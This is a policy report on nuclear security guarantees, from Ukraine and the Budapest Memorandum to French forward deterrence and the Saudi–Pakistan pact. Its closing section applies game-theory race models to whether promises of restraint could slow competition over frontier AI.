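Ukraine has since sought promises of help against a conventional attack. In 2024 Britain, the United States and more than twenty other countries signed security agreements with it, most of them for ten years. Britain and the United States promised to consult Ukraine within 24 hours if Russia attacked again after the current war. Britain also promised to supply weapons and economic aid quickly. These agreements are more specific than clause 6 and apply even if nuclear weapons are not involved, but none commits the partner to send troops. Either side could end the American agreement with six months' notice.

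In January 2026 Ukraine's allies met in Paris and agreed on a framework for guarantees that would begin after a ceasefire. They described Ukraine's army as "the first line of defense and deterrence" and promised to keep arming and training it. The Independent's *What to know about Ukraine allies' security guarantees* lists four further aims: monitoring the ceasefire, deploying a multinational force, agreeing how to respond to another Russian attack, and long-term defence cooperation. Britain and France signed a declaration with Ukraine that they intended to send forces, and Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, said the two countries would set up military hubs across Ukraine.

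A declaration of intent is much weaker than a guarantee. AP's *What to know about Ukraine allies’ security guarantees* (2026) reported that the allies' framework stopped short of binding commitments, that the size and financing of the multinational force were not public, and that many countries would need their parliaments' approval to send troops. UNITED24 Media, an outlet close to the Ukrainian government, reported in *European Leaders Back Multinational Force and Binding Security Guarantees for Ukraine* that Germany, France and Britain have also backed legally binding guarantees.

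The American promise is the least clear. Early in 2026 Zelensky said that an agreement on guarantees with the United States was "ready to be signed at the highest level" (Porokhnia, *Zelenskyy: Security Assurances Agreement with the US is ready for signing*). In Berlin on 19 November, the American envoy Jared Kushner said Trump was willing to consider an arrangement modelled on NATO's Article 5. The next day Trump declined to describe the guarantees before there was a peace deal, according to the Ukrainian news site DSnews. Citing people familiar with the talks, Zadorozhnyy (2026) reported in *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* that American negotiators had privately ruled out both. Zelensky said he had no full answer about who would defend Ukraine or how, and had seen nothing about this "on paper". He also wanted promises that would outlast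 Trump's presidency, "preferably forever, or at least for decades".

On 1 December, Euronews' *Zelenskyy discusses 'concrete' security guarantees with NATO commander* (2026) reported talks in Kyiv between Zelenskyy and General Alexus Grynkewich, the commander of American forces in Europe. By then Ukraine had agreements for aid and consultation and a European plan for a post-war force, but no one had made a binding promise to fight for the country.

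These offers assume that Russia may attack again with conventional forces, and they rely on other countries to respond. In 1994 Ukraine relied mainly on restraint, including Russia's, and the other signatories promised it help only in a nuclear case. An "Article 5-like" promise could be as vague as Article 5 itself, but NATO members also have troops, headquarters and plans behind the article. If the United States provides neither troops nor bases, it will be asking Ukraine to rely on the written promise, which is the weakest part of the NATO arrangement.

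Russia rejects NATO troops in Ukraine, so a force that would arrive only after a ceasefire also gives it a reason to delay the ceasefire. Zadorozhnyy adds that the guarantees strong enough to persuade Ukraine to accept a peace deal may be the ones Russia refuses. Western governments also have to convince Russia that they would fight for Ukraine in a second war, after declining to do so in 2022. They had made no promise to fight before then, so a binding treaty could make Russia more likely to believe them, but probably less than troops would.

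### Libya, North Korea and Iran

After secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. President George W. Bush said that leaders who gave up such programmes would find "an open path to better relations". The United States lifted most sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In March 2011, during an uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians. American, British and French aircraft attacked his forces, NATO took over the campaign, and rebels killed him in October.

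The United States had signed no public treaty promising never to attack Libya, so it did not break a guarantee as Russia did in Ukraine. But Gaddafi had reason to think that disarming had made him safer, and two of the governments he had disarmed to satisfy later helped overthrow him. It is less certain that keeping his nuclear programme would have saved him, because in 2003 most of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were still unassembled and Libya was years from a weapon.

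North Korea received more explicit promises. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, the United States was to give it formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In a 2005 joint statement, the United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking or invading North Korea with nuclear or conventional weapons. In Singapore in 2018, Trump promised unspecified "security guarantees". The United States has not attacked North Korea, but these promises did not persuade it to disarm. North Korea secretly worked on enrichment while the Agreed Framework was in force, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. American leaders also undermined their own assurances, as when Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" in 2002. This was another instance of the assurance dilemma, because the threats meant to make North Korea negotiate also made the promises less believable.

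Iran got sanctions relief but no promise against attack when it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in 2018. In later talks, Iran asked for an assurance that another president would not do the same, but the Biden administration said it could not give one. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, while Iran and the United States were negotiating, and the United States then bombed three nuclear sites. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026. No negative assurance applied, since the weapons were conventional and the United States did not regard Iran as complying with its obligations.

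These attacks weaken but don't refute the argument that North Korea was safe and Iran was not because only North Korea had a bomb. North Korea could already devastate Seoul with artillery before its first nuclear test, and it has a defence treaty with China. Iran had neither protection. Still, any government considering giving up a nuclear programme now needs a reason to believe it would fare better than Gaddafi did.

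### What other governments concluded

Leaders have publicly drawn the lesson that giving up nuclear weapons or the means to build them leaves a state vulnerable. In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to prepare the country for invasion, and Iran's supreme leader mocked Gaddafi for handing over his nuclear equipment. Bill Clinton, who had signed the Budapest Memorandum for the United States, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about persuading Ukraine to give up its weapons. Russia had promised in the same memorandum to respect Ukraine's independence, but in September 2024 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow understood why North Korea regarded its nuclear shield as the bedrock of its independence and security.

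States' actions have been less uniform than their leaders' statements. North Korea had tested two bombs before NATO attacked Libya, so the attack can at most have confirmed a decision North Korea had already made. Iran accepted strict nuclear limits four years after Gaddafi's death, despite what its leader had said about him. No country has left the NPT since North Korea. Kazakhstan and Belarus both received memorandums like Ukraine's; Kazakhstan remains non-nuclear, while Belarus has accepted Russian nuclear weapons on its soil.

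Iran is the hardest case to judge. It has threatened to leave the NPT, as Article X allows, but its threats did not stop European governments from restoring UN sanctions in 2025. SIPRI (2026) notes that the attacks of June 2025 ended continuous international monitoring of Iran's nuclear facilities. Outsiders are therefore less able to tell whether Iran has changed its behaviour.

The dispute over Iran also contributed to the failure of the 2026 NPT review conference. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Earlier drafts had mentioned North Korea's programme, but Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*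 (2026) reported that negotiators had removed even the reference to "denuclearisation" of the Korean peninsula. The conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, though governments still expressed general support for the treaty.

Finland and Sweden changed their policies most clearly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both had stayed outside military alliances throughout the Cold War, but they applied to join NATO within three months of the invasion. Finland became a member in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, and neither started a nuclear weapons programme. Ukraine has also sought NATO membership. In October 2024 Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance, then explained that it was choosing NATO.

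## Can another nuclear power replace the American guarantee?

While Ukraine was asking for American protection, countries that already had it were looking for ways to supplement it. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, told European ministers that "stark strategic realities" kept the United States from focusing mainly on Europe's security. The next month the United States stopped sending Ukraine weapons and intelligence for about a week. Trump also said of allies that spent too little on defence, "If they don't pay, I'm not going to defend them." On his way to NATO's summit that June, he said his commitment to Article 5 depended on the article's definition.

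In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European allies that opposed his demand for Greenland, a Danish territory. He dropped the threat within days and said he would not use force. But Denmark's own guarantor had demanded part of its territory, which is a different danger from abandonment. France was one of the eight, and the other seven have since joined a French plan for nuclear cooperation. Those seven are northern European countries with good reason to fear Russia, so the Greenland dispute may not have been decisive. But Novinite's *Macron Declares Europe’s Nuclear Dawn* lists it among the tensions behind the plan.

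In its defence strategy published that month, the United States asked Europeans to take the main responsibility for their own conventional defence. French officials were already worried about such a change. Chevreuil (2025), a French diplomat, wrote that NATO's nuclear discussions had reportedly become more intense than at any time since the Cold War. But the United States has not withdrawn its nuclear protection. Its officials say the protection will continue, and American nuclear bombs remain in Europe. European governments therefore have to decide how much to spend preparing for a withdrawal that may never happen.

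### What can a small arsenal protect?

At the start of 2026, Russia had about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700, France 290 and Britain 225, according to SIPRI figures cited by the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. France and Britain together had less than an eighth as many as Russia.

French governments have never thought they needed to match Russia's arsenal. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a brochure from the French Ministry for the Armed Forces, states that France must be able to cause damage far greater than anything an aggressor could hope to gain. Britain and France each keep at least one submarine with nuclear missiles hidden at sea, so Russia could not expect to destroy either arsenal in a surprise attack.

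In the threshold model, retaliation from a smaller arsenal must seem more likely in order to deter. An adversary with 1 to gain and 19 to lose from American retaliation should hold back if it thinks retaliation is more than 5 per cent likely. If it would lose only 9 from French retaliation, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. A French promise could therefore deter Russia as well as an American one only if Russia thought France was twice as likely as the United States to keep its promise.

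French officials say that geography makes their promise more believable. Xavier Chatel, President Emmanuel Macron's adviser on strategic affairs, argues that France shares a continent and close economic and social ties with its neighbours. De Gaulle made a similar argument to Kennedy, comparing the Rhine with the Atlantic. But the argument weakens with distance. A Russian army in Germany would be an immediate danger to France, while one in Estonia would still be more than a thousand kilometres away.

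Ford (2026), in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, applies de Gaulle's doubt about the American guarantee to France. He asks why anyone should believe that France would risk Paris for Tallinn or Warsaw if the French did not believe that Americans would risk Chicago for Hamburg. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on Russia at Sciences Po in Paris, also thinks it is unclear whether the Russians are convinced, though she says they are paying attention.

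Small arsenals may help most as an addition to the American one. NATO has long argued that having three governments able to order a nuclear strike complicates an adversary's calculations. Suppose Russia thinks the United States, France and Britain each have a 4 per cent chance of retaliating. If the three decisions were independent, the chance that at least one of them retaliated would be 11.5 per cent, above even the French threshold. But the same fears would restrain all three, and each might wait for another to act, so the true figure would lie between 4 and 11.5 per cent.

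### The problem of a limited attack

A few hundred warheads aimed at cities are best suited to deterring an attack that threatens a country's existence. Russia might instead seize one Estonian border town, or use a single nuclear weapon against a military base and wait for a response. A French president who could respond only by destroying Russian cities, and losing French ones in return, would probably do nothing.

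If France, like the guarantor in the earlier example, counted nuclear war as a loss of 100 and the conquest of its ally Estonia as a loss of 10, it could accept up to a 10 per cent risk of war to defend Estonia. If it counted the loss of one Estonian town as 0.5, it could accept only a 0.5 per cent risk to defend the town. If Russia valued the town at 0.2 and counted nuclear war as a loss of 19, only a risk above about 1 per cent would deter it. Russia could then take the town, although it would not dare to take the whole country.

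RUSI's *Nuclear Deterrence in Shifting Euro-Atlantic Security Architecture* treats this as the main problem for Europe. The British institute recommends stronger conventional forces, especially from allies without nuclear weapons, and wants Britain and France to consider more flexible nuclear forces in the long term. Conventional forces deal more directly with a small land grab, because if an army can hold the town, no president has to risk a nuclear war over it. They would be less help against a single nuclear strike. The Pentagon, which has a much larger arsenal, is interested in limited nuclear options as a way to solve the same problem.

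France rejects graduated nuclear war. Macron has said that French weapons are purely strategic and that France will not return to the idea of using them on a battlefield. France does keep the option of a single, unrepeatable nuclear warning shot to show an enemy that the conflict had changed in nature. That would give a president an option short of attacking cities. But if the enemy continued, it would know that the president had to choose between a full strike and giving way.

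Freedman objects that analysts test small arsenals against the most extreme cases, where they are bound to fall short, when the arsenals only need to deter enough to avoid such cases. He is right that Russia also has to fear the worst case, but it would choose a limited attack precisely to stay well away from that outcome.

### France's forward deterrence

In February 2025 the French analyst Emmanuelle Maitre told Euronews (2025) that France had "neither the will nor the capacity" to replace the United States. She expected that France would not enlarge its arsenal or base nuclear weapons in allied countries. A year later Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and might temporarily deploy nuclear forces to allied countries.

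Macron (2026), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, set out the plan on 2 March at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany. He called it *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. Partner countries can take part in French nuclear exercises, and their conventional forces can support French nuclear operations. In some circumstances, partners' airfields could also host part of France's strategic air force, which flies Rafale fighters that can carry a nuclear cruise missile. Macron compared the dispersed aircraft to an archipelago that would complicate an enemy's planning.

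Macron also ordered more warheads, the first increase since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026), and said France would stop publishing the size of its stockpile. The partners' main contribution would be conventional. He wants them to help build early-warning satellites and radars, air defences and long-range missiles, so that Europe could manage a war below the nuclear level. The plan also calls for secure communications and shared intelligence on threats. In a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times republished as *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, European officials said these links could also serve conventional defence if the United States failed to help.

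Macron said France was not offering a guarantee "in the strict sense". The French president alone would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and France would not share the planning. France would also continue to decide for itself what its "vital interests" are. He said these extend beyond its borders and asked whether the survival of its closest partners could be at risk without affecting them, but he did not define them. He argued that a rigid guarantee would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty.

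As this report defines the term, France's plan gives its partners less than a security guarantee, though France separately has a duty to assist them under NATO's Article 5. Macron refuses to share the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the United States does not share it either. A minister from one partner country joked that the French would let his government take part in their deterrence "as much as the Americans" do. But allies can question American plans in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which France has never joined.

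It is also unclear whether the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons. An Associated Press report in Newsday described deployments of nuclear-armed aircraft, but Ifri, a French research institute, points out that Macron did not mention warheads. Ifri also notes that his French wording implied a deployment only in a crisis, a nuance lost in the English translation. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) says France does not plan to station nuclear weapons abroad.

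The deployments may be meant mainly to protect the aircraft. Ford cites Frank Kuhn's argument that dispersal would help the French air force survive a missile attack on its bases at home. Catherine Vautrin, the French defence minister, gives this some support in *Time for Strategic Clarity*, where she lists greater strategic depth for France as the first objective and demonstrating its commitment to Europe as the second. The two aims are compatible, because an attack on a Polish airfield with French nuclear aircraft on it would also be an attack on France.

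### Who has joined, and who has not

Ten countries take part: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. According to Defence24's *Britain escorts French nuclear strike. Nine more European allies could follow* (2026), Norway joined the first eight in May and Finland followed in September. Italy declined. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, the NATO members most exposed to Russia, do not take part.

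Vautrin says that the European dimension of France's vital interests is not limited to its partners in the plan, and France has soldiers in NATO's force in Estonia. Still, France has been slowest to include the countries where a French promise is hardest to believe. If the Baltic states remain outside the plan, Russia might conclude that France cares less about them, which would make the limited attack described above more tempting.

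France's cooperation with the other countries has moved quickly. In July French Rafales practised aerial refuelling with German fighters, without simulating a nuclear strike. On 20 and 21 October British Typhoons escorted Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike in an exercise called Rummy. Defence24's *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces. Who is next?* (2026) reports a third exercise, held without nuclear weapons in northern Sweden from 16 to 18 November. Swedish aircraft had also taken part in NATO's own nuclear exercise the month before, so Sweden is adding French protection to American protection. The Norwegian foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said the French plan "doesn't replace anything".

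France deals with each partner through a separate steering group. The group with Finland first met on 27 October, according to Defence24's *French Rafale fighters land on a Finnish road* (2026). Officials in partner countries call each other to compare what the French have told them. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, expects the process to take 10 to 15 years, and said Finland had no plans to host nuclear weapons in peacetime.

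France's presidential election in April 2027 could disrupt the plan before then. Marine Le Pen's party, which has a history of warm relations with Putin, leads the polls. The party has implicitly endorsed forward deterrence, partly because it leaves France in full control. But Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear specialist, expects that a president from that party would make France less credible to both Russia and its allies. European governments could become as worried about French elections as they are about American ones.

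### Britain's two offers

Britain and France had already said in the UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025), issued on 10 July, that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated. They also agreed that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025) notes that Britain had never publicly considered such coordination with any country except the United States, and that France had never publicly said it could coordinate its forces with anyone.

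The declaration does not say what kind of response would follow, or who would judge whether a threat is extreme. PISM's *France, UK to Coordinate on Nuclear Deterrence* points out that nuclear use would not be automatic. The declaration's practical result so far is a joint steering group, which first met in Paris on 10 December 2025. British officials also watched a French nuclear exercise for the first time that winter.

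Britain's nuclear promise to Europe is older and more explicit than France's. Britain has assigned its nuclear forces to NATO's defence since 1962, although only the prime minister can order their use. After Macron's speech, the UK government's *Statement by the United Kingdom on UK-France nuclear policy and cooperation* repeated that commitment. However, British submarines carry American-made Trident missiles. Britain could fire them without American permission but would struggle to maintain them for decades without American help. It is therefore badly placed to replace the United States after a complete break, but better placed if an American president hesitated in a crisis.

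In September 2026 General Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Royal Navy, seemed to offer more. He told the Finnish newspaper Iltalehti that British nuclear weapons would back the Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a British-led group of ten northern European countries. ERR News' *Royal Navy chief* reported that British nuclear protection would in future reach members through the JEF as well as through NATO. The JEF can act without the agreement of all 32 NATO members, so this could have mattered if NATO were deadlocked.

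The British embassy in Helsinki then qualified the offer, explaining that all the JEF's members belong to NATO and that the nuclear part of the promise remained within the alliance, according to Centrum.cz's *Londýn vytáhl jaderný trumf proti Moskvě*. In November, the ten countries signed the Northern Navies Initiative in Oslo. Naval Today's *Ten JEF navies launch initiative to operate as one maritime force* (2026) reports that their navies will train and plan together, buy compatible equipment and repair each other's vessels. The article mentions no nuclear commitment. London Loves Business' *‘The risk of conflict is rising’* adds that the initiative creates no new command structure.

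The JEF does include the Baltic states. Together, the French and British groups cover thirteen countries besides France and Britain.

| Countries | French forward deterrence | British-led JEF |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Yes | Yes |
| Belgium, Germany, Greece, Poland | Yes | No |
| Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania | No | Yes |

The Baltic states have gained closer naval cooperation with a nuclear power, and a general has linked that power's weapons to their defence. Their treaty protection has not changed.

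### Pakistan and Saudi Arabia

Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement in Riyadh on 17 September 2025. Eight days earlier Israel had bombed Hamas leaders in Qatar, which hosts a large American air base, and Gulf governments had seen that American protection did not stop the attack. According to the official summary, the two countries will treat aggression against either as aggression against both. They have not published the full text.

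Saudi and Pakistani officials have given different answers about whether their pact covers nuclear weapons. A Saudi official told Reuters that it covered "all military means". Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said on television that his country's capabilities would be available to Saudi Arabia, but he told Reuters that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar". No public document contains a nuclear promise, but neither does the North Atlantic Treaty, and Rapp-Hooper's definition of a nuclear umbrella does not require one. If the pact's text matches the summary, Pakistan would count as a nuclear guarantor under her method.

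Pakistan has no known joint nuclear planning with Saudi Arabia to support their treaty. It says it built its warheads, now about 170, to deter India, and it would have to keep its forces ready for a war with India while helping a distant ally. But Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to strike back, so Pakistan's position against Iran would be closer to that of the United States in April 1949, before the first Soviet nuclear test, than to that of France today. Israel does have nuclear weapons, so a conflict with Israel would raise de Gaulle's question of whether a guarantor would risk its own cities to defend an ally.

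The pact's vagueness may suit both governments. Saudi Arabia's rivals have to allow for a Pakistani nuclear response, while Pakistan has not openly promised one and Saudi Arabia remains within the NPT. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would seek a bomb if Iran got one. If the pact makes a Saudi bomb less likely, it would serve non-proliferation, even though Pakistan never joined the treaty.

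### A new bargain, a European deterrent or national bombs

ENSG's *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (2026), a report by a group of European specialists, compares five options: continued reliance on the United States, a larger role for British and French forces, a common European deterrent, national arsenals, and conventional defence alone. The main dispute is how far any arrangement can do without the United States.

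Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argued in *Foreign Affairs* for a renewed bargain with Washington. The United States would replace its B61 bombs in Europe, which aircraft must carry close to their targets, with missiles that could reach deep into Russia from a distance. Britain and France would develop a long-range nuclear missile that other allies would help pay for and could carry on their aircraft. France would join the Nuclear Planning Group, and the group's European members would also meet without the Americans. The three nuclear powers would still make the final decisions, and the other countries would reaffirm that they would not build nuclear weapons.

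Daalder's military proposal addresses a real weakness. Russian air defences have made the B61 less threatening, while military officials and analysts cited by the Wall Street Journal expect French cruise missiles to get through. But Daalder says more weapons cannot restore trust in American promises, and his bargain still depends on an American president. The bargain's European parts seem more valuable, because they would remain useful if the American part failed.

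Ford thinks Europe could develop its own extended deterrent, perhaps more quickly and cheaply than people assume, but he does not think French forward deterrence is one. He wants a guarantor committed to defending other countries and able to manage escalation in steps. Ifri argues that existing forces could be enough for now if Britain and France changed how they use them and other allies helped more. Ford and Ifri disagree mainly over whether Russia would try a limited attack that allied armies could not stop. If those armies could stop it, France would have less need for smaller nuclear options.

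A jointly controlled European deterrent would raise a further problem, because the NPT forbids France and Britain from transferring control of nuclear weapons to anyone. American officials told the Senate in 1968 that a future federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members, but only if it took over its members' defence and foreign policy. No European government is proposing such a state.

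Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, argues for coordinating the French plan with NATO. Without coordination, he warns, the allies could send Russia conflicting signals, quarrel over bases and increase anxiety about the American umbrella. That anxiety could be self-fulfilling if Americans took European preparations as permission to leave. In 2025, Freedman expected this fear to keep London and Paris from seeking a larger role. France has since sought one, but Macron stressed that he had kept Washington fully informed and that forward deterrence would supplement NATO's nuclear mission.

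Ellison and Tielemans (2026), in *Europeanising NATO*, favour a more independent European approach, but they first ask whether American extended deterrence works now. They also want deterrence to include crisis communication, reassurance and de-escalation. These measures address an adversary's fear of an unprovoked attack, which plans for new missiles tend to neglect. An adversary facing three nuclear powers with separate plans has more reason to fear such an attack, as well as more reason to fear retaliation.

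A state's fallback is still to build its own nuclear weapons. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, has publicly raised the question of a Polish bomb, although most respondents in the survey of officials and experts from sixteen NATO states opposed a national bomb. A Polish bomb would largely remove the doubt about whether anyone would use nuclear weapons to defend Poland, but it would take years to build, under the threat of sanctions and of a Russian attack. Macron presents forward deterrence partly as a way to prevent such programmes, and Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes it the same way.

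There is little evidence yet on whether the French offer reassures anyone. RAND researchers interviewed 18 non-governmental specialists from ten European NATO countries, using imagined crises to discuss Russia's revised nuclear doctrine and the roles of the British and French forces. Such interviews can bring out arguments that a questionnaire would miss, but they cannot measure how much allies trust Paris or London, because they covered fewer than two people per country on average and none spoke for a government. Vipin Narang, who oversaw nuclear policy at the Pentagon under Biden, thinks the French plan is probably better than nothing but no substitute for American protection. Ten governments have accepted the offer on roughly those terms, and none has asked the United States to withdraw its nuclear bombs.

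## Could a guarantee weaken the motives to race on AI?

The United States gave nuclear guarantees partly to remove its allies' reasons for building a bomb. A similar promise about artificial intelligence (AI) would have to remove countries' reasons for rushing to build frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Many people in the race expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at all intellectual tasks, and then to superintelligence, which would far surpass them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a racing country as one whose decisions about frontier AI aim mainly to reach AGI first. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors.

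### Why countries and companies race

Governments may race because they fear what a rival would do if it won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the case for racing rests on four assumptions: that someone can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it alone will be able to dominate everyone else, that a country's security therefore depends on who controls it, and that some other country is racing or soon will. A believable promise not to dominate others would weaken the third assumption. If rivals exchanged such promises, each would also have less reason to expect the other to race.

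Fear of this kind drove the first nuclear race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. It also cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who wrote that the American programme kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Removing the original fear may therefore not be enough to stop a race that has already begun.

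How much a rival has to fear depends partly on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks this unlikely, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads almost at once, in an operation it could never rehearse. Even if it built a perfect missile defence, its enemy could smuggle bombs into its cities. North Korea has only 2 per cent of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and Fearon expects that to remain true even if the invader has AGI. If he is right, countries without nuclear weapons have more reason to fear conquest than China does. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders will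 act on what they believe about AI, and they may overestimate it.

A promise would do less to weaken other motives, such as profit and prestige. A company can sell a better model immediately, whether or not the model leads to AGI, and another country's restraint would not make up for the customers the company lost by slowing down. Governments also compete for prestige. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including one on the importance of prestige in the American–Soviet space race. An assurance that the winner will treat other countries well would not give them the prestige of being first.

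Some developers believe the world will be better off if their own side wins. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states such as China. People who think this may not trust an authoritarian government's promise. A developer may also believe it is more careful than its rivals and less likely to lose control of a powerful system. Even a promise it trusted would not settle its worry about rivals losing control, because a rival could sincerely promise not to dominate anyone and still cause an accident.

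### Allies and rivals need different promises

A country without frontier AI of its own is in much the same position as an ally without nuclear weapons. It may fear that its supplier will cut it off, or that an enemy will use AI against it and nobody will help. A promise of access or protection addresses these fears of abandonment. An access promise would also be safer to keep than a nuclear guarantee, since supplying a model to an ally does not normally expose the supplier's cities to attack. But a country that is far behind is unlikely to win the race, so reassuring it would limit the number of competitors more than it would slow the leaders.

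China has frontier developers and needs to know what the United States would do with a lead. The relevant promise is restraint, like a deterring state's assurance that it will not attack an adversary that refrains from aggression. Mueller thinks reassurance and rewards are more promising with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now. Reputations change slowly, he writes, and when a government's words and actions conflict, others judge it by its actions. A country that races hard will therefore struggle to seem harmless.

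According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In their view, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. China could see an American promise to use a lead in AI responsibly in much the same way, because the promise assumes that the United States will keep the lead.

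Promises to allies can also undermine promises to a rival. If the United States gave its best models to allied armed forces, the allies might feel safer while China saw the move as preparation for war. Mueller suggests that a multinational AI project might instead reassure China, even without Chinese members, if China expected the other members to restrain the United States.

### How enmity leads developers to cut corners

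In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how the fear of losing affects safety. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

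Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster, and so has no reason to let a more careful rival win.

Lower enmity always reduces the danger in this model, but by how much depends on what the teams know. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams with *µ* = 1, meaning a team could make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping every precaution.

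| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, *e* = 0.8 | Risk of disaster, *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 38% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 44% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 59% | 19% |

When both capabilities are known, the leader has to be just fast enough that its rival gains nothing by taking more risks. With a capability gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If enmity falls to 0.2, it can choose full safety. When each team knows only its own capability, enmity matters less. A weak team can win only if its rival is also weak, and in such a close contest it still gains by reducing safety.

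### What a promise would have to achieve

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how strongly a developer would have to believe a promise. If the developer works carefully, it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, and its AI would be 95 per cent likely to be safe. If it works fast, its chance of finishing first rises to 70 per cent, but its AI would be only 80 per cent likely to be safe. Its rival always works carefully. Using the same values for success and disaster, the developer can expect:

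- Careful: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 × (1 − *e*) = 0.95 − 0.475*e*
- Fast: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.95 × (1 − *e*) = 0.845 − 0.285*e*

Working fast benefits a developer only if enmity, *e*, is above about 0.55, and raises the total risk of disaster from 5 to 15.5 per cent. Suppose that *e* is 0.8, and that it would fall to 0.2 if the rival promised not to dominate the loser and kept its word. A developer that believes the promise with probability *p* expects an enmity of 0.8 − 0.6*p*. This drops below 0.55 once *p* is above about 0.41, so the developer can seriously doubt the promise and still decide to work carefully.

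The remaining 0.2 is what the developer would lose in profit and prestige even if the rival behaved well. If those losses alone came to 0.6, no promise of restraint would change its choice, however much it trusted the rival.

The example leaves out the rival's response. If the rival also works fast, a careful developer has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a fast one 50 per cent. Careful work is then worth 0.845 − 0.56*e* and fast work 0.8 − 0.4*e*, so working fast is the better choice once *e* is above about 0.28. If both developers start with *e* at 0.8 and make each other the same promise, the result depends on how much they believe each other.

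| Belief in the other's promise | Expected enmity | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 41% | Above 0.55 | Fast, whatever the rival does |
| 41–86% | 0.28–0.55 | Careful if the rival is careful, fast if it is fast |
| Above 86% | Below 0.28 | Careful, whatever the rival does |

With little trust, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma in which both work fast, although they would be better off if both were careful. With moderate trust, they face what *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) calls a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers restraint but will race if it expects the other to. A promise that is only moderately believable would then need to come with evidence that the developer making it is slowing down. Otherwise, a developer could make the promise just to slow its competitor.

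The example also assumes two equal developers who each choose only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, suggests that a capable laggard very hostile to the leader may deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. Hatz notes that in such models, investing in safety can even raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

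### When is it safer for rivals to know more?

A leader may have to open its laboratories to prove that it is keeping a promise, but its rival would then also learn how far behind it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied when such knowledge makes a race safer. Their model includes luck, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the highest score always wins. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners improves a team's chances more.

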